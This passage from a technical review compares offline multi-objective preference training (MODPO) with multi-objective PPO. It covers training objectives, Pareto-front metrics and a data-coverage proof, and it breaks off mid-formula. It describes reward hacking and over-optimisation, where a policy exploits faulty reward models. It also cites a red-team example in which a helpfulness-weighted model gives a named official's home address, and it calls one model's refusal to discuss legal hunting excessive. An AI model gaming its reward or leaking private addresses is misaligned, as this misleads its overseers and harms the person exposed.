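# Offline multi-objective preference training compared with multi-objective PPO: how close the Pareto fronts are

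## Offline preference training and multi-objective PPO

Preference training adjusts a language model to people's judgements of its answers. Multi-objective preference training does this for several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and lets the developer choose how much each quality counts. In methods based on reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training, learned scorers grade them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Offline methods instead train on a fixed collection of answers gathered beforehand, with a loss much like an ordinary classifier's. The main offline method here is multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*. They say it performs as well as reinforcement learning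 with much less computation.

### One prompt, several answers

Zhou and colleagues give an example of a red-team prompt, a question written to provoke a model into bad behaviour. The user asks for the home address of the Secretary of State. They tested the prompt on three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, each trained with a different weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness. At w = 1.0, the model named Mike Pompeo and gave a street address as his home. At w = 0.4, it gave an office address in Sacramento and a link to the website of California's Secretary of State, a different official. At w = 0.1, it refused on the grounds that the address is private.

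The objectives here are helpfulness and harmlessness, and they conflict on this prompt. With more than two objectives, the single number w becomes a weight vector with one non-negative number per objective, and these numbers sum to 1. Many papers call it a preference vector.

The training signal comes from people who compare answers. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, answer thousands of red-team questions several times each. Crowdworkers then ranked the answers to each question once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two rankings can differ widely because, for example, detailed instructions for making methamphetamine count as both helpful and extremely harmful. Each ranking yields preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The larger release of the dataset has 361,903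 pairs for each objective.

These labels are noisy. Ji and colleagues report that crowdworkers agreed on about 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons. If each comparison was a choice between two options, random answers would agree 50% of the time. PPO and the offline methods both start from data of this kind, so the noise affects both.

A reward model turns pairs into scores. It is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces one number, r(x, y), for a prompt and a response. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

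$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives the recorded choices as high a probability as possible. The scorers that Ji and colleagues obtained this way picked the answer people preferred in 78% of test pairs for helpfulness and 74% for harmlessness.

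### Multi-objective PPO step by step

Multi-objective PPO appears in papers as MORLHF or MOPPO. It starts with a model already trained on example answers to follow instructions. This model also serves as the reference, π_ref.

1. Fit one reward model per objective, using the feedback collected for that objective.
2. Fix a weight vector w.
3. Draw a batch of prompts and have the current model write a response to each.
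4. Score every response with all the reward models, add up the scores in the proportions given by w, and subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.
5. Update the model so that responses with better-than-expected scores become more likely.
6. Go back to step 3 until training ends. Then choose the next w and start again from the original model.

In symbols, each run looks for the model π that maximises

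$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where **r** is the list of scores from the reward models, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference, and β sets how much that movement costs.

Suppose an explicit answer scores 2 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and a refusal scores −1 and 2. With a helpfulness weight of w = 0.4, the explicit answer totals −1.0 and the refusal 0.8, so training favours refusing. With the same scores and w = 0.9, the totals are 1.5 and −0.7, so training favours the explicit answer.

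The KL penalty is needed because reward models sometimes score responses wrongly. A model trained hard enough to raise its score will produce responses that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the penalty as a way to keep training stable when the reward model is noisy or wrong. *Safe RLHF* (2023) shows the usual implementation, in which the reward model gives one score at the last token of the response, while the penalty applies at every token and is measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

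Step 5 needs another network, a value function, which predicts the reward still to come from an unfinished response. PPO trains it because the final score measures how good a whole response was, but not whether it was better or worse than the model's usual response to such a prompt. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), the value function starts as a copy of the reward model. The loop in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) uses the value function's predictions to estimate how much better or worse than expected each response was, updates the language model, and then refits the value function to the rewards received. PPO also clips updates to limit how much each one can change a token's probability, and this limit has to be tuned too.

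This process trains one model for one weight vector w. The reward models can be reused for the next weight vector, but the reinforcement learning has to start over. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarded soups* that a small change in the weights can change the solution a lot, so a coarse grid of weights may miss trade-offs that users want, while a fine grid requires many runs. Zhou and colleagues used six weights in their safety experiments.

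### The offline route

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the sampling loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same penalised objective with a single reward and used the fact that its best solution has a known form: the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Turned around, this gives the reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model compares two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss written directly in terms of the language model:

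$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)\right]$$

The average is over the logged pairs, and π_θ is the model being trained. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs the model currently ranks incorrectly. Training is a classification problem that needs no separate reward model, no value function and no newly generated responses.

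It matters which model generated the logged responses. In the procedure of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model generates them. But people often prefer to reuse public datasets, whose source model may be unavailable, so the paper recommends first training the reference model on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch between the model and the data. The safety experiments on MODPO were a favourable setting for an offline method, because Zhou and colleagues started from a reproduction of the same Alpaca model that had produced the BeaverTails answers.

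MODPO extends DPO to several objectives in two stages. One objective, say helpfulness, must have a dataset of preference pairs. In the first stage, which is done only once, the developer trains or downloads a reward model for every other objective. Zhou and colleagues call these margin reward models. The second stage trains one model per weight vector on the helpfulness pairs, using a classification loss. This is the DPO loss with a rescaling and an added margin term, equal to the weighted difference between the two responses' scores on the other objectives. If the more helpful response in a pair is also far more harmful, the margin weakens the model's learned preference for it and can reverse it. The change to DPO takes two lines of code.

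In the safety experiments, the harmlessness scorer was a language model trained with DPO, so it also served as the final model when harmlessness was the only objective. The question-answering experiments used existing public scorers for relevance, factuality and completeness. A developer with no preference data can still use MODPO by labelling pairs of responses at random, which adds a dummy objective that doesn't change the optimum.

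| What training needs | Multi-objective PPO | MODPO |
|---|---|---|
| Logged preference pairs | To fit reward models | To train the language model itself, for at least one objective |
| Reward models | One per objective | One for each objective except that of the main dataset |
| Fresh responses from the model in training | Throughout every run | None |
| Value function | Trained alongside the model | None |
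| Frozen starting model | Yes | Yes |
| Work for each new w | A reinforcement learning run | A classification run |

DPO with one objective needs no reward model, but MODPO with two objectives normally still needs a scorer for one of them, so it is a little misleading to describe MODPO as training without reward models. Compared with multi-objective PPO, it mainly avoids the sampling and the value function.

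PPO can find good responses that are not in the dataset, because it samples from the current model and scores the results. However, the reward model may have to score text unlike anything it was trained on. An offline loss uses only the responses in the dataset, so the model's behaviour elsewhere depends on how it generalises from them.

DPO can also be done online, so comparing DPO with PPO does not always compare offline with online training. In online DPO, the current model writes new pairs during training, another model or a scorer labels them, and the model trains on them with the DPO loss. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) describes a version for several objectives, MO-ODPO, and builds on the same idea. Good results for such methods are weak evidence about MODPO, because these methods use fresh samples and MODPO does not.

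### Pareto fronts

When each method produces a range of models, researchers compare the methods using Pareto dominance, a concept from multi-objective optimisation. One model Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. Take three models with average helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1.5, 1.5). The model at (2, 2) dominates the one at (1.5, 1.5), but neither it nor the model at (3, 1) dominates the other. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the Pareto front as the set of models that no attainable model dominates. Moving along the front to a model that scores higher on one objective therefore always means a lower score on at least one other.

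Weighted sums are a convenient way to find points on the Pareto front. If every weight is positive, a model that maximises the weighted sum must lie on the front, because any improvement on one objective that didn't worsen the others would have raised the sum. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) note in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that at the ends, where some weight is zero, it may still be possible to improve the ignored objective without worsening the others. The KL penalty complicates this slightly because it makes closeness to the starting model another quality to trade against the rewards, so Zhou and colleagues also plot reward against KL.

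Weighted sums may miss part of the Pareto front. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that the outcomes that are best under some linear weighting form only a subset of the front, and where the front bends inward, no choice of w reaches the points in that region. Multi-objective PPO and MODPO share this limitation, so it gives neither an advantage.

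In practice, nobody knows where the true Pareto front lies. Rame and colleagues note that better data, a better starting model or better settings could always push it outward, so a front only has meaning relative to a training procedure. A plot in which MODPO reaches the PPO front therefore shows only that it has reached the front of one PPO implementation with one set of hyperparameters.

### Serving many weightings

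Classical multi-objective PPO and MODPO both train one model per weight vector, so the developer has to run a separate optimisation and store a separate model for each trade-off.

Merging models requires less training. In Rewarded Soups, the method of Rame and colleagues, the developer trains one PPO model per objective from a shared starting point, then averages the models' parameters in the proportions given by w. Two objectives take two training runs, and any trade-off between them can then be produced by averaging, without further training. The working hypothesis is that a merged model scores at least as well on each objective as the corresponding weighted average of the single-objective models' scores. Zhou and colleagues tested the same method with DPO models under the name DPO soups.

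One can also train a single model that takes the weights from its prompt. Lee and colleagues put a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's question and train with PPO across many weightings, focusing on those where the model currently performs worst. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, their model gave a list when all the weight was on helpfulness, a list with advice about licences when the weights were equal, and a refusal when all the weight was on harmlessness. The refusal seems excessive, since hunting is a legal pastime. *AMoPO* (2025) objects that methods steered through the prompt often lack the flexibility to adapt to different objectives.

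How a method handles many weightings is separate from whether it trains offline. But it affects the compute comparison, because a PPO method that covers all the weightings in one run is much harder to beat than one that needs a run for each.

### The claim under test

MODPO appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2024. In the abstract, Zhou and colleagues state that it has, in theory, the same optimal solutions as multi-objective PPO, and that it "matches or outperforms existing methods" in safety alignment and long-form question answering. They add that it produces its Pareto front with about a third of the compute that MORLHF uses.

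## How two Pareto fronts are compared

To check whether MODPO matches multi-objective PPO, researchers have to compare two sets of models. Sometimes every model from one method is dominated by some model from the other, so the other method's front is better. More often the fronts cross, with one method ahead at balanced weights and the other at the extremes. Researchers then summarize each front with a few metrics, and which method wins can depend on the metrics they choose.

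### Hypervolume

The most common number is hypervolume. With two objectives, one picks a reference point worse than all the models, draws a rectangle from it to each model's pair of scores, and measures the total area that the rectangles cover. For a set S of score vectors and a reference point z,

$$\mathrm{HV}(S; z) = \Lambda\Big(\bigcup_{q \in S} [z, q]\Big)$$

where [z, q] is the box with z and q at opposite corners, and Λ is its area, or its volume if there are more than two objectives. Larger is better. According to *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013), hypervolume is the only common measure that always gives a higher value to a set that dominates another. So it gets the easy cases right, and the difficulty is with fronts that cross.

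Suppose method A produces one model with scores (3, 3), and method B produces two, with scores (1, 4) and (4, 1). None of these models dominates another. From the reference point (0, 0), A's hypervolume is 3 × 3 = 9. B's models cover two rectangles of area 4 that overlap in a square of area 1, so its hypervolume is 4 + 4 − 1 = 7, and A scores higher. From (−5, −5), the same models give A a hypervolume of 8 × 8 = 64 and B a hypervolume of 54 + 54 − 36 = 72, so B scores higher.

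With the reference point at (−1, −1), A and B both have a hypervolume of 16, and B leads from every point further out on that diagonal. Moving the reference point away adds strips to each hypervolume, and the only scores that affect their length are the method's best on each objective. B's best is 4 on both objectives and A's is 3, so B gains more. A distant reference point therefore favours methods with extreme models.

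In a similar example from *Dominance Move* (2017), where lower objective values are better, one set leads by 44 to 40 with the reference point (11, 9) but trails by 48 to 49 with (10, 11). *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) uses this effect deliberately, recommending a distant reference point when the person choosing among the solutions cares most about the extremes.

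Work on language models has no single convention for choosing the reference point. Elsewhere, according to *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022), the usual choice is the nadir point, which combines the worst value on each objective, or a point slightly beyond it. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) set the reference point at −0.1 on every objective. Lee and colleagues take the lowest score that any compared method gets at any weight and subtract a tenth of the range. Under their rule, adding one very poor method can move the reference point for all the others and perhaps change their order.

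Hypervolumes from different experiments are therefore rarely comparable, even within a paper. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) evaluate Rewards-in-Context (RiC), a supervised method that writes target reward values into the prompt. For humour and helpfulness, RiC's hypervolume is 6.692 in their main comparison. In a later test, with different weights and a reference point of (−3, −3), it is between 16.3 and 16.7. They warn readers not to compare the two because the later weights don't span the whole front. But leaving out parts of a front can't increase its hypervolume, and this one more than doubled, so the reference point is a likelier cause.

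The number of models also affects the hypervolume. If method B also had a model at (3, 3), its hypervolume from (0, 0) would be 11. An experimenter who trained the same method only at equal weights would have just the middle model and report 9, although the method was no worse. Adding a model can never lower the hypervolume, so the method with more weights has an advantage. He and colleagues evaluated their own method at eleven weights and multi-objective PPO at five, and trained MODPO at one. A fairer comparison would use only the weights that all the methods share.

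### Spread, and service at the requested weight

A few good models with wide gaps between them can have a large hypervolume, so coverage of the front needs a separate measure. Sparsity measures these gaps, and lower is better. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* calculates it by sorting the N models by each objective in turn, squaring the differences between neighbouring scores, adding up all the squares and dividing by N − 1. For example, two models that score (1, 4) and (4, 1) have a sparsity of 18, and adding a third that scores (3, 3) lowers it to 5.

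A method whose models are all nearly identical gets an excellent sparsity score. With only one model, the formula divides by zero. *Merge and Guide* (2025) adds that evaluating language models takes so many resources that researchers usually have only a few points, which makes sparsity less convincing.

He and colleagues instead use the average distance between all pairs of models, and count a larger distance as better. Fronts with more widely spread models score higher, but adding a model in the middle can lower the score. In the same example, adding the model at (3, 3) lowers the average from about 4.2 to 2.9.

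Neither hypervolume nor these measures of spread check whether a user who asks for a particular trade-off gets it. For that, let J(w) be the average scores of the model that the method supplies for weight vector w, and let s(w) = w · J(w) be its weighted return. Three measures follow from it:

- The inner product is the average of s(w) over the tested weights.
- The worst-served return is the lowest s(w).
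- The gap is the highest s(w) minus the lowest.

Three hypothetical methods show how these measures give conflicting results. Each method receives the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). The first returns the correct model for each pair of weights, the second always returns the same model, and the third returns the first method's models in reverse order. Hypervolume uses (0, 0) as its reference point.

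| Method | Scores at the three weights | Hypervolume | Sparsity | Inner product | Worst-served return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the weight | (4, 1), (3, 3), (1, 4) | 11 | 5 | 3.67 | 3 | 1 |
| Ignores the weight | (3, 3), (3, 3), (3, 3) | 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Reverses the weight | (1, 4), (3, 3), (4, 1) | 11 | 5 | 1.67 | 1 | 2 |

Hypervolume and sparsity can't distinguish the first method from the third, which gives users the opposite of what they ask for, and the worst-served return can't distinguish the first from the second. The gap is smallest for the method that ignores the weight. Lee and colleagues, who report the gap, warn about this and interpret it alongside the worst-served return and the plotted front.

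The inner product works best in this example, but it is an average, so it can be high even when the models do badly at one weight. It also undervalues models where the front bends inward. If a third model beside (1, 4) and (4, 1) scored (2, 2), neither of the others would dominate it, but at equal weights its return would be 2 against their 2.5. Kong and colleagues therefore also report Tchebyshev utility, which takes the largest weighted shortfall from the best attainable score on any objective. If 4 is the best attainable score on both objectives, the shortfall at equal weights is 1 for the balanced model and 1.5 for the other two, so the balanced model ranks first. Since multi-objective PPO and MODPO both optimise weighted sums, the inner product is a reasonable test of the two.

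He et al. also check the order of the models with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A perfect ordering scores 1. But tau doesn't measure how good the models are or how far apart they are. On humour and helpfulness, Rewarded Soups had a perfect tau but the lowest hypervolume of the four methods.

This disagreement also occurs with real models. Lee and colleagues compared five methods on summarising Reddit posts, with one reward model for the quality of the summary and another for its faithfulness to the post. Four different methods came first on the four measures:

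- Their own method, MAESTRO, had the highest hypervolume.
- Panacea, which sets the weights inside the model's adapter layers, had the highest inner product.
- Bone Soups, a variant of Rewarded Soups that trains its experts on mixed rewards, had the highest worst-served return.
- RiC had the smallest gap.

Panacea came first on inner product but last on the other three measures. On the BeaverTails questions, by contrast, MAESTRO came first on all four measures for both pairs of objectives, so the choice of measure hardly matters there.

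### How far the models have moved

Scores from the training reward models usually rise as a model moves further from its starting point. When fronts are compared on reward alone, one method's front may therefore lie outside another's only because its KL penalty was weaker. Reward hacking may also account for part of the lead.

A fair comparison is therefore KL-matched. Using the same weight vector for both methods, the experimenter trains models at several values of β, plots weighted reward against KL divergence, and compares the methods at equal divergence. The divergence is estimated by sampling responses from the trained model and averaging log(π/π_ref) over them. PPO already generates such samples during training, but DPO and MODPO require a separate sampling step.

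*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) makes this kind of comparison on a single objective for DPO and three variants, using β values of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. It also reports, from earlier work, that the performance of offline methods of this family commonly rises and then falls as KL divergence grows. An experiment with only one β could therefore compare one method at its peak with another well past its peak.

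Setting β to the same number for both methods isn't enough. Lee and colleagues work through a case with M objectives. A separate model trained only for objective m has an optimum proportional to π_ref exp(r_m/β). Now take a single model for all weightings, and suppose that it ignores the weight in its prompt and that the weights average 1/M per objective. Its optimum is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1 + \dots + r_M}{M\beta}\right)$$

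so each reward pulls only 1/M as hard, and β would have to fall to β/M to compensate. A real model follows its prompt to some extent, so this is only a rough correction. When they reduced β from 0.2 to 0.1 on HH-RLHF, another dialogue dataset, the front improved. But they also doubled the KL target of the adaptive controller, a mechanism that adjusts the penalty during training to keep the divergence near a chosen value, and they accept that this may explain part of the gain.

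The KL target can differ even when the published KL coefficient β is the same. He et al. and Lee et al. both list a coefficient of 0.2 for PPO on the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but He et al. set the target at 6 and Lee et al. set it at 3.

### Scaling, selection and chance

Reward models have no natural unit, so researchers often rescale their scores. He and colleagues use

$$r' = \frac{r - r_{\mathrm{mean}}}{2\,r_{\mathrm{std}}} + 1$$

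with a running mean and standard deviation. An average response then scores 1, and a response two standard deviations better scores 2. All the methods in a comparison need the same mean and standard deviation, or each would be graded against its own average.

Rescaling one objective does not change the ranking by hypervolume if the reference point is rescaled too, but it can change the ranking by weighted return. At equal weights, a model scoring (2, 1) has a return of 1.5, which is lower than the 2 of a model scoring (1, 3). If the first objective's scores are multiplied by four, the models score (8, 1) and (4, 3), and the first model has the higher return, 4.5 to 3.5.

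Reward scale also matters in training. Lee and colleagues note that in online DPO with several unscaled rewards, the reward that varies most determines which response counts as preferred. Equal weights can therefore represent different trade-offs in two experiments, or for two methods in the same experiment if only one rescales its rewards. Evenly spaced weights also don't produce models evenly spaced along the front, so the choice of weights affects which parts of the front an experiment covers.

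Evaluators must also choose which checkpoint, or saved version, of each model to test. Picking the one with the best test scores favours lucky checkpoints and the method with more checkpoints to choose from. *APEX* (2026), a study of vision-language models, computes hypervolume over ten checkpoints from training. This is a sensible way to follow progress during a run, but the result isn't comparable with a front that has one final model per weight.

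Selecting on separate validation prompts avoids this problem. Lee and colleagues did so when they tuned the two baselines they had to reimplement. They also left out one step of Bone Soups because the released code tuned that step on validation data that overlapped with the training data.

Hyperparameters also move whole fronts. Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO and Bone Soups at three learning rates and found that the fronts shifted outward or inward and changed length, although MAESTRO stayed ahead at each rate. Comparing one method at its best learning rate with another at a poor one could easily make the worse method look better.

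Results vary with the random seed. Over five seeds on the summarisation task, mean hypervolume was 1.478 for MAESTRO (standard deviation 0.111) and 1.470 for Bone Soups (0.026), which is a tie. For harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, it was 10.590 for MAESTRO (0.221) and 9.475 for Bone Soups (0.107), which is a real difference. RiC's hypervolume for humour and helpfulness varied by about 11% of its mean, so a lead of that size over RiC in a single run would be weak evidence.

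### Conflict between the objectives

The objectives limit what any method can achieve. If two reward models ranked all responses identically, the same response would be best for both, and the front would be a single point. If they conflict strongly, no trained model can score near the maximum on both, and the front runs from high scores on one to high scores on the other.

Lee and colleagues measured the conflict between reward models before any multi-objective training. They took responses from the starting model and counted how often two reward models ranked a pair the same way. Unrelated reward models would agree 50% of the time, so a lower figure indicates conflict.

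| Dataset | Pair of scorers | Agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless and helpful | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| BeaverTails | Harmless and helpful | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| BeaverTails | Humorous and helpful | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| HH-RLHF | Humorous and helpful | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| Reddit summaries | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 |
| Reddit summaries | Summary quality (DeBERTa scorer) and faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.185 |

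On the last pair, which uses a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO's front collapsed to a single point, and even multi-objective PPO's front spread out only slightly. Lee and colleagues conclude that there is little trade-off between objectives that barely conflict.

Weak conflict is probably only part of the explanation. Suppose the starting model's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread on both objectives and correlation ρ. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective then shifts the average scores in proportion to (1, ρ) when all the weight is on the first objective, and (ρ, 1) when it is all on the second. The distance between these two ends is proportional to 1 − ρ, which is about 1.65 for harmlessness and helpfulness and about 1.19 for the last pair, using the measured rank correlations for ρ. Weak conflict should therefore make the front roughly 30% shorter,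 not reduce it to a single point. Perhaps the summaries' scores also varied too little for training to shift the averages far.

Whatever the cause, we would learn little about either method from a tie between MODPO and PPO on such a pair, because the front is too small for them to differ much. Harmlessness and helpfulness are a much better test.

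## The proof that both methods share an optimum, and its dependence on data coverage

In theory, MODPO and multi-objective PPO have the same best model for every weight vector. The proof is correct but assumes ideal conditions, including data coverage, which means that the logged responses include those the best model would give. MODPO depends on coverage much more than PPO does.

### Deriving the loss

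Both methods aim to maximise the weighted reward minus the KL penalty. Consider the model

$$\pi^*_{\mathbf w}(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_{\mathbf w}(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z, the partition function, adds up the rest of the expression over all possible responses, so that the probabilities sum to 1. For any model π and any prompt, a little algebra then gives

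$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z_{\mathbf w}(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_{\mathbf w})$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So π*_w is the only optimum, regardless of which algorithm is used to find it.

Taking logarithms expresses the weighted reward in terms of the optimal model:

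$$\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*_{\mathbf w}(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z_{\mathbf w}(x)$$

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Zhou and colleagues remove it using preference pairs. Suppose annotators labelled the pairs for objective k, and write w₋ₖ and r₋ₖ for the weights and rewards of all the other objectives. Solving for the reward of objective k gives

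$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*_{\mathbf w}(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} - \mathbf w_{-k}\cdot\mathbf r_{-k}(x,y) + \beta\log Z_{\mathbf w}(x)\right]$$

As in DPO, the term with Z cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two responses to the same prompt. Replacing the optimal model with the model in training, and the true rewards of the other objectives with learned ones, gives the MODPO loss:

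$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right) - \frac{1}{w_k}\mathbf w_{-k}\cdot\big(\hat{\mathbf r}_{-k}(x,y^+) - \hat{\mathbf r}_{-k}(x,y^-)\big)\right)\right]$$

The last term is the margin. With a single objective, w_k is 1, the margin disappears and the formula becomes the DPO loss.

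The proof must also show that this way of writing r_k doesn't rule out the true reward. Zhou and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, since such rewards produce the same preferences and the same optimal model. They then prove that, for any reward r and any function g(x, y), some model π makes β log(π/π_ref) − g equivalent to r. That model is the optimum for the reward r + g. With β/w_k in place of β, and g equal to the weighted sum of the other rewards divided by w_k, the model that represents the true r_k is π*_w.

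### The conditions

Zhou and colleagues proved that, for each w, the MODPO loss and the PPO objective have the same optimum, so the ideal fronts coincide point by point. The proof doesn't establish how good a model is when its loss is only close to the minimum. It requires the following conditions.

| Condition | Does MODPO need it? | Does PPO need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model | Yes | Yes, if it learns rewards from pairs |
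| Learned rewards are correct | Yes, for the margin rewards | Yes, for all the rewards |
| The model class is rich enough to contain π*_w | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled data are unlimited | Yes | Yes, to learn the rewards |
| Logged responses cover what the optimum would say | Yes | Only in a weaker form |
| Training finds the optimum | Yes, for a classification loss | Yes, for reinforcement learning, which is usually harder |

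An error in the learned margin rewards leads to the same faulty optimum in the offline method as in PPO with the same scorer. Dividing by w_k does not enlarge the error in the final model, because the term the model has to fit is also divided by w_k.

If the model class is too small to contain π*_w, the two methods select different models from it. PPO selects the model with the smallest KL divergence to π*_w, averaged over the model's own responses. MODPO selects the model that best fits the labels on the logged pairs, but that fit may be poor on the responses the model then generates.

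Unlimited data is also a strong assumption, because annotators often label a pair only once, which makes the preference look certain. Unless similar pairs counteract this, the loss keeps falling as the preferred response's probability rises without limit relative to the other's. A reward model can overfit in the same way, but PPO still applies its KL penalty afterwards to the responses that the policy generates.

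### When the main objective has little weight

The loss divides by w_k, so it is undefined at w_k = 0. The optimum is still defined there, as the best model for the other objectives, but the loss becomes very steep as w_k approaches 0.

If two responses have rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), then under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators comparing them on the first objective prefer the first response 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, equal weights and an untrained model, the loss is 0.31 on a pair where the first response is preferred and 1.31 on a pair where the second is. If the first objective's weight, w_k, is 0.01, the losses become about 0 and 99. The model should then shift strongly towards the second response, but the 73% of labels that favour the first give almost no gradient, so nearly all the learning comes from the other 27%. The minimum is still in the right place with unlimited data,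 but training on few pairs will probably be erratic.

Zhou and colleagues mostly avoid very small weights on the main objective. For the harmlessness end of the safety front, they reuse the harmlessness model from the first stage, and in the two-objective question-answering experiments the smallest weight on the main objective is 0.1. Their random-label version gives the dummy objective a weight of 1 and puts all the real objectives in the margin, so the loss always divides by 1 rather than by a small weight. They used this version to combine relevance, factuality and completeness at weights in steps of one third, including zero.

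### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. Response a has rewards (1, 0), b has (0, 1), and c is a compromise with (0.9, 0.9). The starting model gives them probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The weights are equal and β = 0.1.

The weighted rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. Multiplying each starting probability by exp(reward/β) gives about 72.7, 72.7 and 162.1, and dividing by their sum gives c a probability of about 53%. The optimal model therefore scores about 0.71 on both objectives.

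Now suppose the dataset contains only pairs of a and b, labelled for the first objective. If Δ is a's log-ratio minus b's, the quantity inside σ for a pair where a wins is 0.2Δ + 1. Annotators prefer a with probability σ(1), so the average loss is smallest at Δ = 0, where a and b keep their starting ratio of one to one. The loss depends only on this ratio, whatever the probability of c, so all the models below reach the same minimum.

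| Model | Probabilities of a, b and c | Average scores | Weighted reward minus KL penalty | MODPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true optimum | 0.236, 0.236, 0.527 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.573 | 0.582 |
| The starting model | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | (0.51, 0.51) | 0.508 | 0.582 |
| Almost always c | 0.005, 0.005, 0.99 | (0.90, 0.90) | 0.514 | 0.582 |
| Never c | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.498 | 0.582 |

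Training begins at the starting model, which is already a minimum, so on average training doesn't change it. Adding pairs that include c would help, because they determine how much probability c should gain relative to a and b, but adding more a-b pairs would not. If the starting model writes four responses to each prompt, however, c appears among them for only about 8% of such prompts.

This gap in the data affects the middle of the front far more than its ends. With all the weight on the first objective, the optimum gives response a about 98.5% of the probability, and a-b pairs are enough to come very close to it. With equal weights, however, leaving c at 2% gives scores exactly halfway between the two ends, the same as choosing between the two single-objective models by coin toss. Multi-objective training may therefore need better coverage than ordinary DPO, because responses that do well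 on several conflicting objectives are likely to be rare in the logs.

At the start, PPO generates c in about 2% of samples. If its reward models score c correctly, c receives a much higher reward than the average response, so PPO increases the probability of c and can approach the optimum over many updates.

But the reward models may have been trained on the same a-b pairs, in which case their scores for c are guesses. Suppose c's true rewards are (0.1, 0.1), but the reward models give it (0.9, 0.9). PPO again puts about 53% on c, and the true scores fall to (0.29, 0.29). The starting model would have scored (0.49, 0.49), so MODPO does better by not raising c's probability. This is an example of reward over-optimisation, and it shows that sampling new responses helps only if the reward models score them accurately.

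### Coverage theorems for one objective

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves theorems about this difference for DPO and for reinforcement learning with a single reward. It assumes that the logged responses come from the reference model and compares two coverage conditions.

Global coverage requires a constant C_glo such that, for every model π, every prompt and every response,

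$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

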